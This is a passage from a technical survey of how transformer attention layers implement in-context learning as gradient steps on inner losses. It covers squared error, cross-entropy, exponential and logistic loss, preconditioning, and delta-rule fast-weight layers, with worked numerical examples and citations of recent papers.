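A layer of linear attention only adds and multiplies, so it can't compute the inverse. The training loss favours the closest approximation, and two symmetries determine what that is. Reversing the sign of $w$ and the noise reverses all the labels and is equally likely, which rules out any contribution from terms of even degree in the labels. Rotating all the inputs doesn't change their distribution either, so no direction deserves special treatment. What remains is a multiple of $X^\top y=\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the best multiple is

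$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E\,[\hat w\cdot X^\top y]}{\mathbb E\,\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2}.$$

The scalar $\eta$ is chosen to bring $\eta X^\top y$ as close as possible to the ridge solution on average. With these optimal weights, the value is the label times $\eta$, with no starting prediction subtracted. The training loss leads to a squared-error step because the layer is too simple to solve the regression outright.

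The size of the shortfall follows from a similar theorem in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). Without noise, and with standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, the optimal learning rate for $n$ demonstrations is $n/(n+d+1)$ if the loss is averaged over the demonstrations. The expected squared error is then $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ of the error from always predicting zero. With 10 demonstrations in 10 dimensions, this is $11/21$, or 52%. Least squares would have no error, since 10 noise-free examples determine the function.

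Mahankali and colleagues also considered nonlinear targets. If rotating the inputs or reversing the function's sign leaves the distribution of target functions unchanged, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on the squared error of a linear model. Neural networks of any depth with random Gaussian weights in their first and last layers meet this condition. The architecture therefore fixes the form of the inner loss, even when no linear model could fit the data.

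The step may then be useless. Suppose every target function is either $\lVert x\rVert^2$ or $-\lVert x\rVert^2$, with equal probability. These functions meet the theorem's conditions, and one demonstration is enough to tell which one applies. But each function has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, while the layer's output must change sign. The optimal learning rate is therefore zero, so the best layer doesn't use the demonstrations.

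These theorems identify the minimum of the training loss but do not prove that training reaches it. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes this gap in the work of Ahn and colleagues. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that training does reach the minimum for a single linear layer, if the initial weights are suitable and training is idealised as a continuous process.

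### Preconditioned steps

When some inputs vary more than others, the ordinary gradient gives too much weight to the directions with large inputs. The earlier example with true weights $(1,1)$, inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and labels 2 and 1 shows the problem. Starting from zero, the gradient step points along $(4,1)$, and even with the best learning rate it leaves 11% of the initial squared error. Multiplying the step by the preconditioner

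$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(4,1)$ into $(1,1)$, which is the exact answer.

In an attention layer, $A$ goes into the product of the key and query matrices, so the score between a demonstration and the query becomes $x_i\cdot Ax$. Preconditioning therefore changes how the layer measures the similarity of inputs but leaves the values unchanged, so each value can still be an error on a label.

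If $g$ is the gradient of the squared error, a small step $-\eta Ag$ changes the loss by about $-\eta\,g\cdot Ag$. This change is negative whenever $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $g\cdot Ag>0$ for every nonzero $g$, so the step lowers squared error even if it doesn't follow the direction of steepest descent.

It usually isn't the ordinary gradient of any other loss either. As a function of the current weights, the update is

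$$U(w)=A\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)\,x_i ,$$

and its matrix of derivatives is $-AS$, where $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. A loss exists only if this matrix is symmetric. With the $A$ above and a single demonstration at $(1,1)$, the rows of $AS$ are $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and $(1,1)$, so the condition fails.

Squared error is still the right loss to name. If we write $w=A^{1/2}u$ and take an ordinary gradient step on $u$, then $w$ moves by $-\eta Ag$. So preconditioned descent is ordinary descent on the same loss in different coordinates, and it stops at the same weights, where the gradient is zero. A full description of the step needs both the loss and $A$.

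Training finds such steps when the inputs call for them. For inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much they vary in each direction and together, Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best single layer uses $\Sigma^{-1}$ as its preconditioner. They assumed that the true weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. Ahn and colleagues assumed equal variation in all the true weights and got a preconditioner that also depends on the number of demonstrations. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, it multiplies the gradient by

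$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose the variances in two directions are 4 and 1. A full correction would scale the second direction by four times as much as the first. The formula gives a ratio of 3.9 with 100 demonstrations, but only 2.6 with 5. The extra term weakens the correction when there are few demonstrations, because they may not represent the distribution well.

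This preconditioner is part of the stored weights, so it suits the average prompt. Deeper models can adapt to the particular one. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant they call GD++ matched the models closely. In addition to updating the labels, each layer of GD++ changes the inputs:

$$x_j\leftarrow Hx_j,\qquad H=I-\gamma S .$$

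Here $S$ comes from the prompt's own inputs. If it has sizes 4 and 1 along two directions, then $\gamma=0.1$ multiplies the inputs by 0.6 and 0.9 along those directions, and the sizes become 1.44 and 0.81. A single learning rate now suits both directions better. The score in the next layer is $x_i\cdot H^2x$, so in terms of the original inputs the step is also preconditioned, by $H^2$.

Deep models matched the construction less completely than one-layer models did. To fit a five-layer model, the researchers needed separate values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$ in each layer, 10 parameters in all. Averaging the trained and constructed weights, which had worked for a single layer, increased the loss. The construction therefore explains the deep models' predictions well, but it explains their weights less well.

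The theory is weaker for deep models too. Ahn and colleagues proved that if the keys and queries contain only the inputs and the values contain only the label slot, then $L$ layers take $L$ preconditioned steps on squared error. They characterised the best weights for two layers, under further restrictions. For more layers, they showed only that the gradient of the training loss can be made arbitrarily small with weights that precondition by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and they proved a similar result for a generalised GD++. The training loss can have near-zero gradients at several settings of the weights, and these need not all be minima.

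Their experiments suggest that training does reach these solutions. They trained a three-layer model under the same restrictions, using 20 demonstrations with five-dimensional inputs of unequal variance. Over five runs, the training loss fell almost to zero and the learned matrices approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The matrices came no closer to multiples of the identity, which plain gradient descent would have required. But the restrictions already forced the model to take preconditioned steps, so training determined only the preconditioner.

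### Softmax attention and larger models

Softmax attention can approximate the same step by combining heads. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a single layer of softmax attention from random initial weights. When the layer had two or more heads, some learned positive key–query weights and others negative ones, and the heads' output weights on the labels summed to nearly zero.

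A two-head example shows how this works. Let the first head's scores be $\beta\,x_i\cdot x$ for a small positive $\beta$. With $n$ demonstrations, each softmax weight is approximately

$$\frac1n\big(1+\beta\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x\big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. If the values are the labels, the head outputs the average label $\bar y$ plus a term proportional to $\beta$. A second head with scores $-\beta\,x_i\cdot x$ and a reversed output gives $-\bar y$ plus the same term. Their sum is

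$$\frac{2\beta}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

He et al. call this debiased gradient descent. Together, the two heads act as if each value were the label minus the average label. The average serves as a very crude prediction, though neither head stores it. When the inputs had unequal variance, the trained layer learned a preconditioned version. A single head instead learned a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on demonstrations near the query, and had higher error.

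Long prompts can make a single softmax head behave linearly, and with infinitely many Gaussian tokens, its output is exactly a linear function of the query. Boursier and Boyer (2025) use this fact in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* to prove that training on sufficiently long regression prompts brings the error arbitrarily close to the optimum. With infinitely long prompts, the trained weights give a gradient step from zero, preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$. The theorem doesn't specify how long a finite prompt must be, and it assumes Gaussian inputs and a particular form of initial weights. In their five-dimensional experiments, linear attention had lower error than softmax attention throughout, though the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

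Larger models often do better than the known constructions would allow. Akyürek and colleagues found that a trained 16-layer transformer matched least squares more closely than it matched one gradient step. Very small models can also outperform the constructions. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a trained model with masked linear attention had an error comparable to that of four gradient steps, though it seemed too small to take four steps by the known method. A construction in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses three layers to approximate just two steps. Matching the error of $k$ gradient steps is therefore weak evidence that a model takes $k$ steps.

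A better test is to change the scale of the labels. When gradient descent on squared error starts from zero weights, its prediction is linear in the labels after any number of steps, so tripling every label triples the prediction and raises the squared error ninefold. This also holds with preconditioning, as long as the preconditioner depends only on the inputs.

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) ran a test of this kind on 12-layer transformers trained for polynomial regression. On linear functions with coefficients between −1 and 1, as in training, the transformers' mean squared error was 0.000009. When the range of the coefficients was tripled, it rose to 0.62, a factor of about 69,000. The error of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, a standard method that is linear in the labels, rose by a factor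 of 9.5.

The models therefore don't carry out gradient descent on squared error over the wider range, although they might approximate it within the training range. One reason is a final normalisation step, outside attention, that limits the size of the representation used to compute the answer, so the predictions level off as the targets grow. But when Naim and colleagues trained a model without that step, its error still grew sharply. They also found that when the data change, attention can concentrate on a small part of the prompt, so most of the demonstrations have little influence on the answer.

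## Why one step from zero fits several losses at once

Most theorems about single attention layers concern a gradient step from zero weights, where each value is just a scaled label. Squared error produces this step, but so do many other losses, including some that would lead to very different weights after more steps. A perfect match with one step from zero therefore can't show which of these losses the layer reduces.

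### The shared gradient

Take a linear model with one output, $w\cdot x$, and labels of $+1$ or $-1$. The margin of an example is $m_i=y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$, which is positive when the prediction has the right sign. Since $y_i^2=1$, the squared error $\tfrac12(y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2$ equals $\tfrac12(1-m_i)^2$, so it depends only on the margin. The same is true of the agreement objective and of two standard classification losses, exponential loss and logistic loss. (Logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes.)

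If $\ell(m)$ is the loss on one example, a gradient step is

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\sum_i g(m_i)\,y_ix_i,\qquad g(m)=-\ell'(m).$$

For every such loss, the gradient step is a weighted sum of the same vectors, $y_ix_i$. The losses differ only in the weight $g(m_i)$, which we can think of as the size of the error.

| Loss | $\ell(m)$ | Error size $g(m)$ | $g(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$ | $1-m$ | 1 |
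| Agreement | $-m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{-m}$ | 1 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $1/(1+e^{m})$ | ½ |

At $w=0$ every margin is zero, so every example has the same error size. The gradient is then $-g(0)\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the learning rate can absorb the constant $g(0)$.

The general condition covers several outputs and other kinds of label. Let $\ell(z,y)$ be the loss when the model outputs $z$ and the target is $y$. The gradient at $W=0$ is a multiple of $-\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$ for every set of demonstrations exactly when

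$$-\nabla_z\,\ell(0,y)=c\,y,$$

with the same positive $c$ for every label. In other words, when the model outputs zero, the error signal must be proportional to the target. With labels of $\pm1$, any smooth loss that depends on the margin and slopes downwards at zero meets this condition.

Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, trained a simplified linear attention layer on classification tasks. Its prediction for an input $x$ was $\big(\tfrac1N\sum_i y_ix_i\big)^\top Wx$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. They describe this as one preconditioned step from zero on "the logistic or squared loss", acknowledging that either loss fits.

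Checking how well the layer fits its demonstrations doesn't identify the loss either. Frei and Vardi proved that when the inputs have many dimensions and the classes differ only slightly, such a layer can reproduce every demonstration label, including labels flipped by noise, and still classify new inputs almost as well as possible. When the layer classifies one of its own demonstrations, the sum in the formula includes that input's inner product with itself, which in high dimensions can outweigh its products with all the other inputs. The demonstration's own label then determines the prediction, whichever loss we assume.

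### Two examples and four losses

A small example shows how the losses lead to different results after the first step. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have labels $+1$ and $-1$, and the query is $(0,1)$. Gradient descent starts from zero. The step size is ½ for every loss except logistic loss, which has a step size of 1 because its error at zero is half as large.

The vectors $y_ix_i$ are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which sum to $(0,-1)$. The first step therefore gives $w=(0,-0.5)$ and a query prediction of $-0.5$ for all four losses.

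At these weights, the first example has a margin of 0 and the second a margin of 0.5. The query is at right angles to the first input, so its prediction now changes only through the second example, whose error size depends on the loss:

| Loss | Error size of the second example × step size | After one step | After two steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −2 |
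| Exponential | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.80 | −∞, logarithmically |
| Logistic | 0.38 | −0.5 | −0.88 | −∞, logarithmically |
| Agreement | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −∞, at a constant rate |

Minimizing squared error leads to $w=(1,-2)$, the only weights that reproduce both labels exactly. The agreement objective adds $(0,-0.5)$ at every step, so the prediction for the first input stays at zero and that example is never classified, even though the loss keeps falling.

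For exponential and logistic loss, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens when some linear model can classify every example correctly. The weights grow without limit, roughly as $\hat w\log t$ after $t$ steps, where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The direction of $\hat w$ is called the maximum-margin direction. Here $\hat w=(1,-2)$, so the prediction for the query falls roughly as $-2\log t$. (For exponential loss, their result needs a step size below 1 divided by the current total loss. A step size of ½ is exactly at this limit at the start and within it after one step.)

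Three of the losses therefore lead to weights in the same direction, but this is a coincidence of having only two examples, both of which determine the maximum margin. Adding a third input, $(3,0)$, with label $+1$ doesn't change $\hat w$, because its margin under $(1,-2)$ is already 3. But squared error also penalises margins above 1, so its minimum moves to $(0.4,-1.4)$. Squared error would then give a negative prediction for a new input at $(5,2)$, while exponential or logistic loss would eventually give a positive one.

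Small steps make the losses harder to tell apart. When the margin $m$ is close to zero, $e^{-m}$ is approximately $1-m$, so exponential loss and squared error have nearly the same second step as well as the same first one. Logistic loss with a doubled step size has an error size of about $1-m/2$, which falls half as fast.

### Cross-entropy with several classes

With more than two classes, the condition on the error signal fails for cross-entropy, but the predictions still match. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, proved this as their Proposition 3.1. Let $y_i$ be a one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other $C-1$ classes. The model's class probabilities are $\text{softmax}(Wx)$, and one step on the average cross-entropy of $n$ demonstrations gives

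$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\text{softmax}(Wx_i)\big)x_i^\top .$$

At $W=0$ every class has probability $1/C$. Writing $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of ones, the scores for a query $x$ after the step are

$$W_{\text{new}}x=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)-\frac{\eta}{nC}\Big(\sum_i x_i\cdot x\Big)\mathbf 1 .$$

The last term adds the same number to every class's score. The softmax ignores such shifts because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so

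$$\text{softmax}(W_{\text{new}}x)=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)\Big).$$

The scores inside the last softmax are exactly what a squared-error step from zero would give. For example, with three classes, one demonstration of the first class with input 1, a query of 1 and $\eta=1$, cross-entropy gives scores of $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ and squared error gives $(1,0,0)$. Softmax turns both into probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

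A linear attention layer can compute these scores by using the inputs as keys and the one-hot labels, scaled by $\eta/n$, as values. The values can omit the starting prediction of $1/C$ because it doesn't change the output of the final softmax.

The way we encode the labels matters, however. Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, trained linear attention with a logistic loss on two classes, but encoded the labels as 0 and 1 and used a single score, with the other class's score fixed at zero. A logistic step from zero would then be proportional to $\sum_i(y_i-\tfrac12)x_i$. Their layer can't compute the part of this sum that comes from the ½. Every term in its output multiplies one entry of the query by two entries of a demonstration, whereas $\sum_i x_i\cdot x$ needs only one entry from each demonstration, and no entry holds a constant that could serve as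 the other. With unlimited training prompts, the best layer in their simplified model instead uses a multiple of

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

to which only the demonstrations of class 1 contribute. This is a squared-error step with targets of 0 and 1, although the training loss was logistic.

The missing ½ makes the prediction noisier. In Rysmakhanov and colleagues' set-up, the inputs are standard Gaussian, so along any direction unrelated to the classes, $y_ix_i$ has a variance of ½ and $(y_i-\tfrac12)x_i$ has a variance of ¼. Longer prompts average out this noise. In the limit of long prompts, unlimited training prompts and no penalty on the weights, Rysmakhanov and colleagues show that the layer's output equals the true log-odds of the two classes, so a layer can give correct probabilities without taking a logistic step.

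### What trained classifiers learn

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether training produces the step they had constructed. For each prompt, they drew five random class vectors on a sphere and gave each input the class of the nearest one. Each prompt contained 100 demonstrations, 20 from each class, and each token joined an input to its one-hot label. They trained one attention layer with cross-entropy on the query's label.

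The linear layer closely matched one gradient step from zero with the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 prompts. The two gave similar predictions and responded to small changes in the query in nearly the same way. On 512 test prompts, they had similar losses and confidence. This is good evidence that the layer computes $\sum_i y_i(x_i\cdot x)$. But a squared-error step followed by the same final softmax would have matched just as well, so the match isn't evidence for cross-entropy over squared error.

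Softmax attention corresponds to a step in a different space. If every input has length 1, we can measure similarity with the kernel $k(x_i,x)=\exp(-\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A cross-entropy step from zero in this kernel's feature space gives scores of $\tfrac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i,x)$. Softmax attention also divides by the total similarity, which amounts to a learning rate of

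$$\eta(x)=\frac{c\,n}{\sum_i k(x_i,x)}$$

for some constant $c$. The rate is lower when many demonstrations lie near the query. This is the same query-dependent normaliser that complicates Ren and Liu's account, but it does less harm here. In a step from zero, the learning rate multiplies every class's score equally, so it changes the model's confidence but not which class comes first.

The experiments fit this prediction. A kernel step with a fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the trained softmax layer, but had a higher loss. A fixed rate must be a compromise between queries in sparse regions, where one class usually dominates, and queries in crowded regions, where several classes may be close together. The width $\sigma$ mattered more for accuracy. When Dragutinović and colleagues fixed $\sigma$ at 1 and kept the variable rate, the layer lost much of its advantage over linear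 attention.

With five-dimensional inputs, the trained softmax layer was nearly identical to the kernel step with a variable rate. With ten dimensions there were small differences, which Dragutinović and colleagues attribute to unfinished training. In some training runs, the layer learned to attend to the most distant demonstrations and rule out their labels. The kernel step has positive constants and describes only the more common method, which is to copy labels from similar demonstrations.

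The gradient-step solution doesn't always last either. In a further experiment, they added an MLP and used only a few fixed sets of class vectors, which the model could memorise. With 16 sets, the model's accuracy on new class vectors rose and then slowly fell. The attention weights resembled the constructed ones at the peak, but not at the end of training.

### Errors in the attention weights

In these one-step results, the errors all have the same size. A model that takes more steps must make the sizes unequal, which the squared-error construction of von Oswald and colleagues does by changing the values. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives a construction in which the values stay fixed and the attention weights encode the errors.

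Their demonstrations enter as products $z_i=y_ix_i$, which an MLP could compute from a token that holds $x_i$ and $y_i$ separately. The final token holds a weight vector $\theta$, which is also what the model must output. The loss is the average exponential loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i},\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}\,z_i .$$

Dividing the gradient by the loss gives

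$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_i s_i z_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}} .$$

The $s_i$ are softmax attention weights with $-\theta$ as the query and $z_i$ as the keys. If the values are $\alpha z_i$ and a skip connection adds the old $\theta$, each layer computes

$$\theta_{l+1}=\theta_l-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_l)}{L(\theta_l)} .$$

Zhang and Cao call this normalised gradient descent. The result is exact and needs one attention head per layer. They contrast it with an earlier construction by Bai and colleagues, which used multi-head attention with a different activation to approximate ordinary gradient descent on logistic loss. The number of heads that construction needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for an approximation error of $\epsilon$.

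In the two-example case, starting from zero with $\alpha=1$, both attention weights are ½ and the first layer gives $(0,-0.5)$, as before. In the second layer the weights are 0.62 and 0.38, because the second example now has the larger margin. The new weight vector is about $(0.24,-0.88)$, so the prediction for the query $(0,1)$ is −0.88, the same as for logistic loss. The predictions differ for the query $(1,0)$, where the normalised step gives 0.24 and the logistic one gives 0.12.

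Attention weights always sum to one, so they depend only on the relative sizes of the errors. If all the errors fell by half, the update would stay the same. In the two-example case, the attention weights approach 0.6 and 0.4, and each layer then adds about $(0.2,-0.4)$ to the weight vector. Plain gradient descent on exponential loss moves in the same direction, $(1,-2)$, but there the weight vector grows logarithmically instead of at a constant rate. With $n$ demonstrations and $L$ layers, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $\log n/(\alpha L)$. For plain gradient descent, it shrinks only at about the rate $1/\log L$, so similar accuracy would require exponentially more layers.

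Even this exact construction doesn't determine a unique loss. Since $\nabla L/L$ is the gradient of $\log L$, each layer also takes an ordinary gradient step on the logarithm of the exponential loss. The two losses rank all weight vectors in the same order, so this ambiguity matters much less than the one at zero.

Someone who measured only the value vectors would find $\alpha y_ix_i$ in every layer and might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't use its current predictions. The error appears only when we multiply each value by its attention weight. The construction also works under a causal mask, because the demonstrations' keys and values don't depend on $\theta$. Only the final token needs the current weights, and it can attend to everything before it.

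### Training with a gradient-descent teacher

Zhang and Cao then trained a single softmax layer to copy a different rule, the plain gradient step $\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_0)$, given a prompt and a starting vector $\theta_0$. They drew $\theta_0$ at random from the unit sphere. A nonzero start was essential because $L(0)=1$, which makes the plain and normalised steps identical at zero.

The trained layer still performed the normalised step. Zhang and Cao proved that, with enough demonstrations and small enough training steps, training brings the layer close to the constructed weights with learning rate $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs. In high dimensions, a random $\theta_0$ is nearly at right angles to the true classifier, so $L(\theta_0)$ is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ on most prompts. Multiplying the learning rate by this factor cancels the typical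 effect of dividing by $L(\theta_0)$, so the normalised step matches the teacher as well as it can.

Zhang and Cao interpret this as a sign that transformers are "not merely algorithm imitators", but their lemma supports a more modest reading. Training from zero keeps the layer's matrices in a form with only two adjustable numbers, and any positive values of those numbers give a normalised step on rescaled inputs. The layer cannot implement a plain gradient step, because the softmax always divides by the total. The architecture fixed the form of the update and training set its scale, as with the best single layer of linear attention.

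The experiments with repeated layers are more informative. Zhang and Cao applied the trained layer repeatedly to prompts with 500 demonstrations, using inputs from three distributions that differed from the training distribution. Its outputs stayed close to normalised gradient descent at every depth and came nearer to the true classifier than plain gradient descent did. They also trained looped models, which reuse one layer 5, 10 or 20 times, to predict the true classifier without a gradient-descent teacher. The 20-layer model learned matrices with the structure of the construction. This is good evidence that training can find the method when a model has a separate slot for the weight vector and receives labels already multiplied by inputs, though an ordinary language prompt provides neither.

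### Scores in place of labels

Demonstrations can also include scores. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026), a prompt contains several earlier outputs for the same input, each with a numerical score, and an instruction to produce an output with a higher score. No example states the correct answer, so squared error on a label doesn't apply. The natural comparison is with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average.

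Kaneko and Baldwin built a linear attention layer in which the key–query product equals the score $r_i$ and the value is the output's vector $u_i$. The layer adds $\tfrac{\eta}{N}\sum_i r_iu_i$ to the current state $h$. As in Zhang and Cao's construction, the attention weights contain the feedback and the values contain the direction.

To compare this with REINFORCE, suppose the probability of output $u$ is proportional to $\exp(h\cdot u)$. The derivative of $\log P(u_i)$ with respect to $h$ is $u_i-\bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities. If $\tilde r_i$ is the score minus the average score, the $\tilde r_i$ sum to zero and the average vector drops out:

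$$\sum_i\tilde r_i\,(u_i-\bar u)=\sum_i\tilde r_i\,u_i .$$

Kaneko and Baldwin make clear that the match is exact only with these centred scores and this simple output layer. With raw scores of 61 and 78, for example, the layer moves the state towards both outputs, while REINFORCE with an average-score baseline moves it away from the output that scored 61.

The exact case also brings back the agreement objective. For a fixed set of outputs, the normalising constant cancels from $-\sum_i\tilde r_i\log P(u_i)$ as well, leaving

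$$-\sum_i\tilde r_i\,(h\cdot u_i).$$

This is linear in $h$, so the two objectives have the same gradient everywhere, and repeating the step produces the same updates for both. The updates differ only when the model generates new outputs and receives new scores, as REINFORCE ordinarily requires.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested five open-weight language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using eight scored outputs per prompt. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. When they shuffled the scores, the correlation was within 0.03 of zero. They also compared the changes in log-probability with those from one real REINFORCE step on the same outputs. The cosine similarity was above 0.45 for every model and task, where 1 means the same direction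 and 0 means no relation.

These results show that the models use the scores, but they are weak evidence for a policy-gradient step. The prompt explicitly asks for a higher-scoring output, so any model that follows the instruction should favour the better examples, whatever mechanism it uses. The examples also appear in ascending order of score, so some of the correlation could come from the extra influence of later examples. Position can't easily explain all of the correlation, because erasing the score tokens' representations in later layers sharply reduced it. Kaneko and Baldwin themselves describe the connection for ordinary prompts as a structural analogy.

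### Observations that separate the losses

To tell the losses apart, we need nonzero predictions before the update. One way to get them is to start the model from nonzero weights. For example, the second step in the two-example case is equivalent to a first step from the weights $(0,-0.5)$, where the four losses all give different updates.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, studied training tasks that encourage such a starting point. In their regression tasks, the true weights vary around a shared average $\beta^*$ that isn't zero. They proved that the best combination of linear attention and a linear MLP predicts with the weights

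$$\beta^*+\Gamma\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (y_i-\beta^*\cdot x_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations and $\Gamma$ is a preconditioner. The stored weights supply $\beta^*$, and the update contains real residuals. An agreement step from the same point would use $y_i$ in place of $y_i-\beta^*\cdot x_i$. With many demonstrations, it would take a typical task from $\beta^*$ to about $2\beta^*$, when the correct answer is to stay where it is. This theorem thus separates squared error from agreement in a way that the theorems about steps from zero can't. It describes the best possible weights, however, and Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches them only for a simpler version of the model.

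They also trained six-layer GPT-2 models on tasks with 20-dimensional inputs. When every entry of $\beta^*$ was 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without them. When $\beta^*$ was zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without them. The MLPs clearly help a model handle a shared average, but these losses don't show how the larger models use the demonstrations.

Adding layers, or applying one layer repeatedly, can also produce nonzero predictions. One can then measure how much each demonstration contributes to the next update and compare that with its current margin. The table gives the error sizes, scaled so that each loss equals 1 at zero.

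| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 20.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | 1.91 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Examples with extreme margins are the most useful for telling the losses apart. Only squared error reverses the contribution of an example that the model already classifies correctly with a large margin. A badly misclassified example dominates an exponential-loss step, but in a logistic step it counts less than twice as much as an example with zero margin.

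Comparing examples within a single update is safer than comparing predictions for one query, because each layer may have its own learning rate. In the two-example case, any of the four losses would predict −0.75 for the query $(0,1)$ with the right second step size. The ratio between the two examples' contributions would still differ, at 0.5 for squared error, 0.61 for exponential loss, 0.76 for logistic loss and 1 for agreement. Normalising the exponential step leaves its ratio at 0.61, so telling the normalised and plain versions apart requires step sizes from several layers. A learned preconditioner could also turn the update for one loss into the update for another on any one prompt. But a preconditioner stored in the model's weights stays the same across prompts, so a test over many prompts with different margins can still separate the losses.

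## Attention-like layers whose inner loss is chosen by the designer

With an ordinary attention layer, researchers have to infer from the update which loss it might descend. In some newer layers, the designer picks the loss, and at each token the layer computes that loss's gradient and uses it to change a small set of weights. We then know which loss the update came from, but not whether the layer is useful because it lowers that loss.

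Irie and Gershman call these changing weights "fast weights" and the stored ones, such as $W_K$ and $W_V$, "slow weights". In the simplest designs, the fast weights form a single matrix $S$, and the layer outputs $Sq$ for a token with query $q$.

### The delta rule and a repeated key

Linear attention adds each new key-value pair to $S$ regardless of what $S$ already contains. Schlag and colleagues pointed out that the layer therefore can't edit a pair it has already stored. A long text also overloads the memory, because $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ orthogonal keys, and pairs with overlapping keys interfere.

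They replaced the additive write with a version of the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. Suppose that $S$ should return $v_t$ when it receives $k_t$. The squared error on this one pair, and its gradient, are

$$\ell_t(S)=\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t-v_t\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla\ell_t(S)=(Sk_t-v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

One gradient step from $S_{t-1}$ with learning rate $\beta_t$ gives the delta rule:

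$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The layer reads what $S$ currently returns for the key and writes only the difference between that and the value. Each step is online, using one key-value pair, unlike the batch steps of von Oswald and colleagues. The agreement objective gives the same formula without the $S_{t-1}k_t$ term.

A repeated key shows the difference. Suppose three tokens share a key of length 1 and have the values 2, 2 and 5, and $S$ starts at zero. The table shows what $S$ returns for that key after each write.

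| Value written | Additive write | Delta rule, $\beta=1$ | Delta rule, $\beta=\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 3.25 |

The additive memory returns the sum of all values written under the key, so it returns 4 and 9 although no token had either value. With $\beta=1$ the delta rule returns the latest value, and with $\beta=\tfrac12$ each write moves the stored value halfway to the new one. In the design of Schlag and colleagues, a learned function of the token sets $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so a trained layer can overwrite at some tokens and write almost nothing at others.

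Their training algorithm processed tokens strictly one after another, which made large models impractical. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, removed this obstacle for the design, known as DeltaNet. Part of their solution was to write the memory as a sum of outer products:

$$S_t=\sum_{i\le t}u_i\,k_i^\top,\qquad u_i=\beta_i\,(v_i-S_{i-1}k_i).$$

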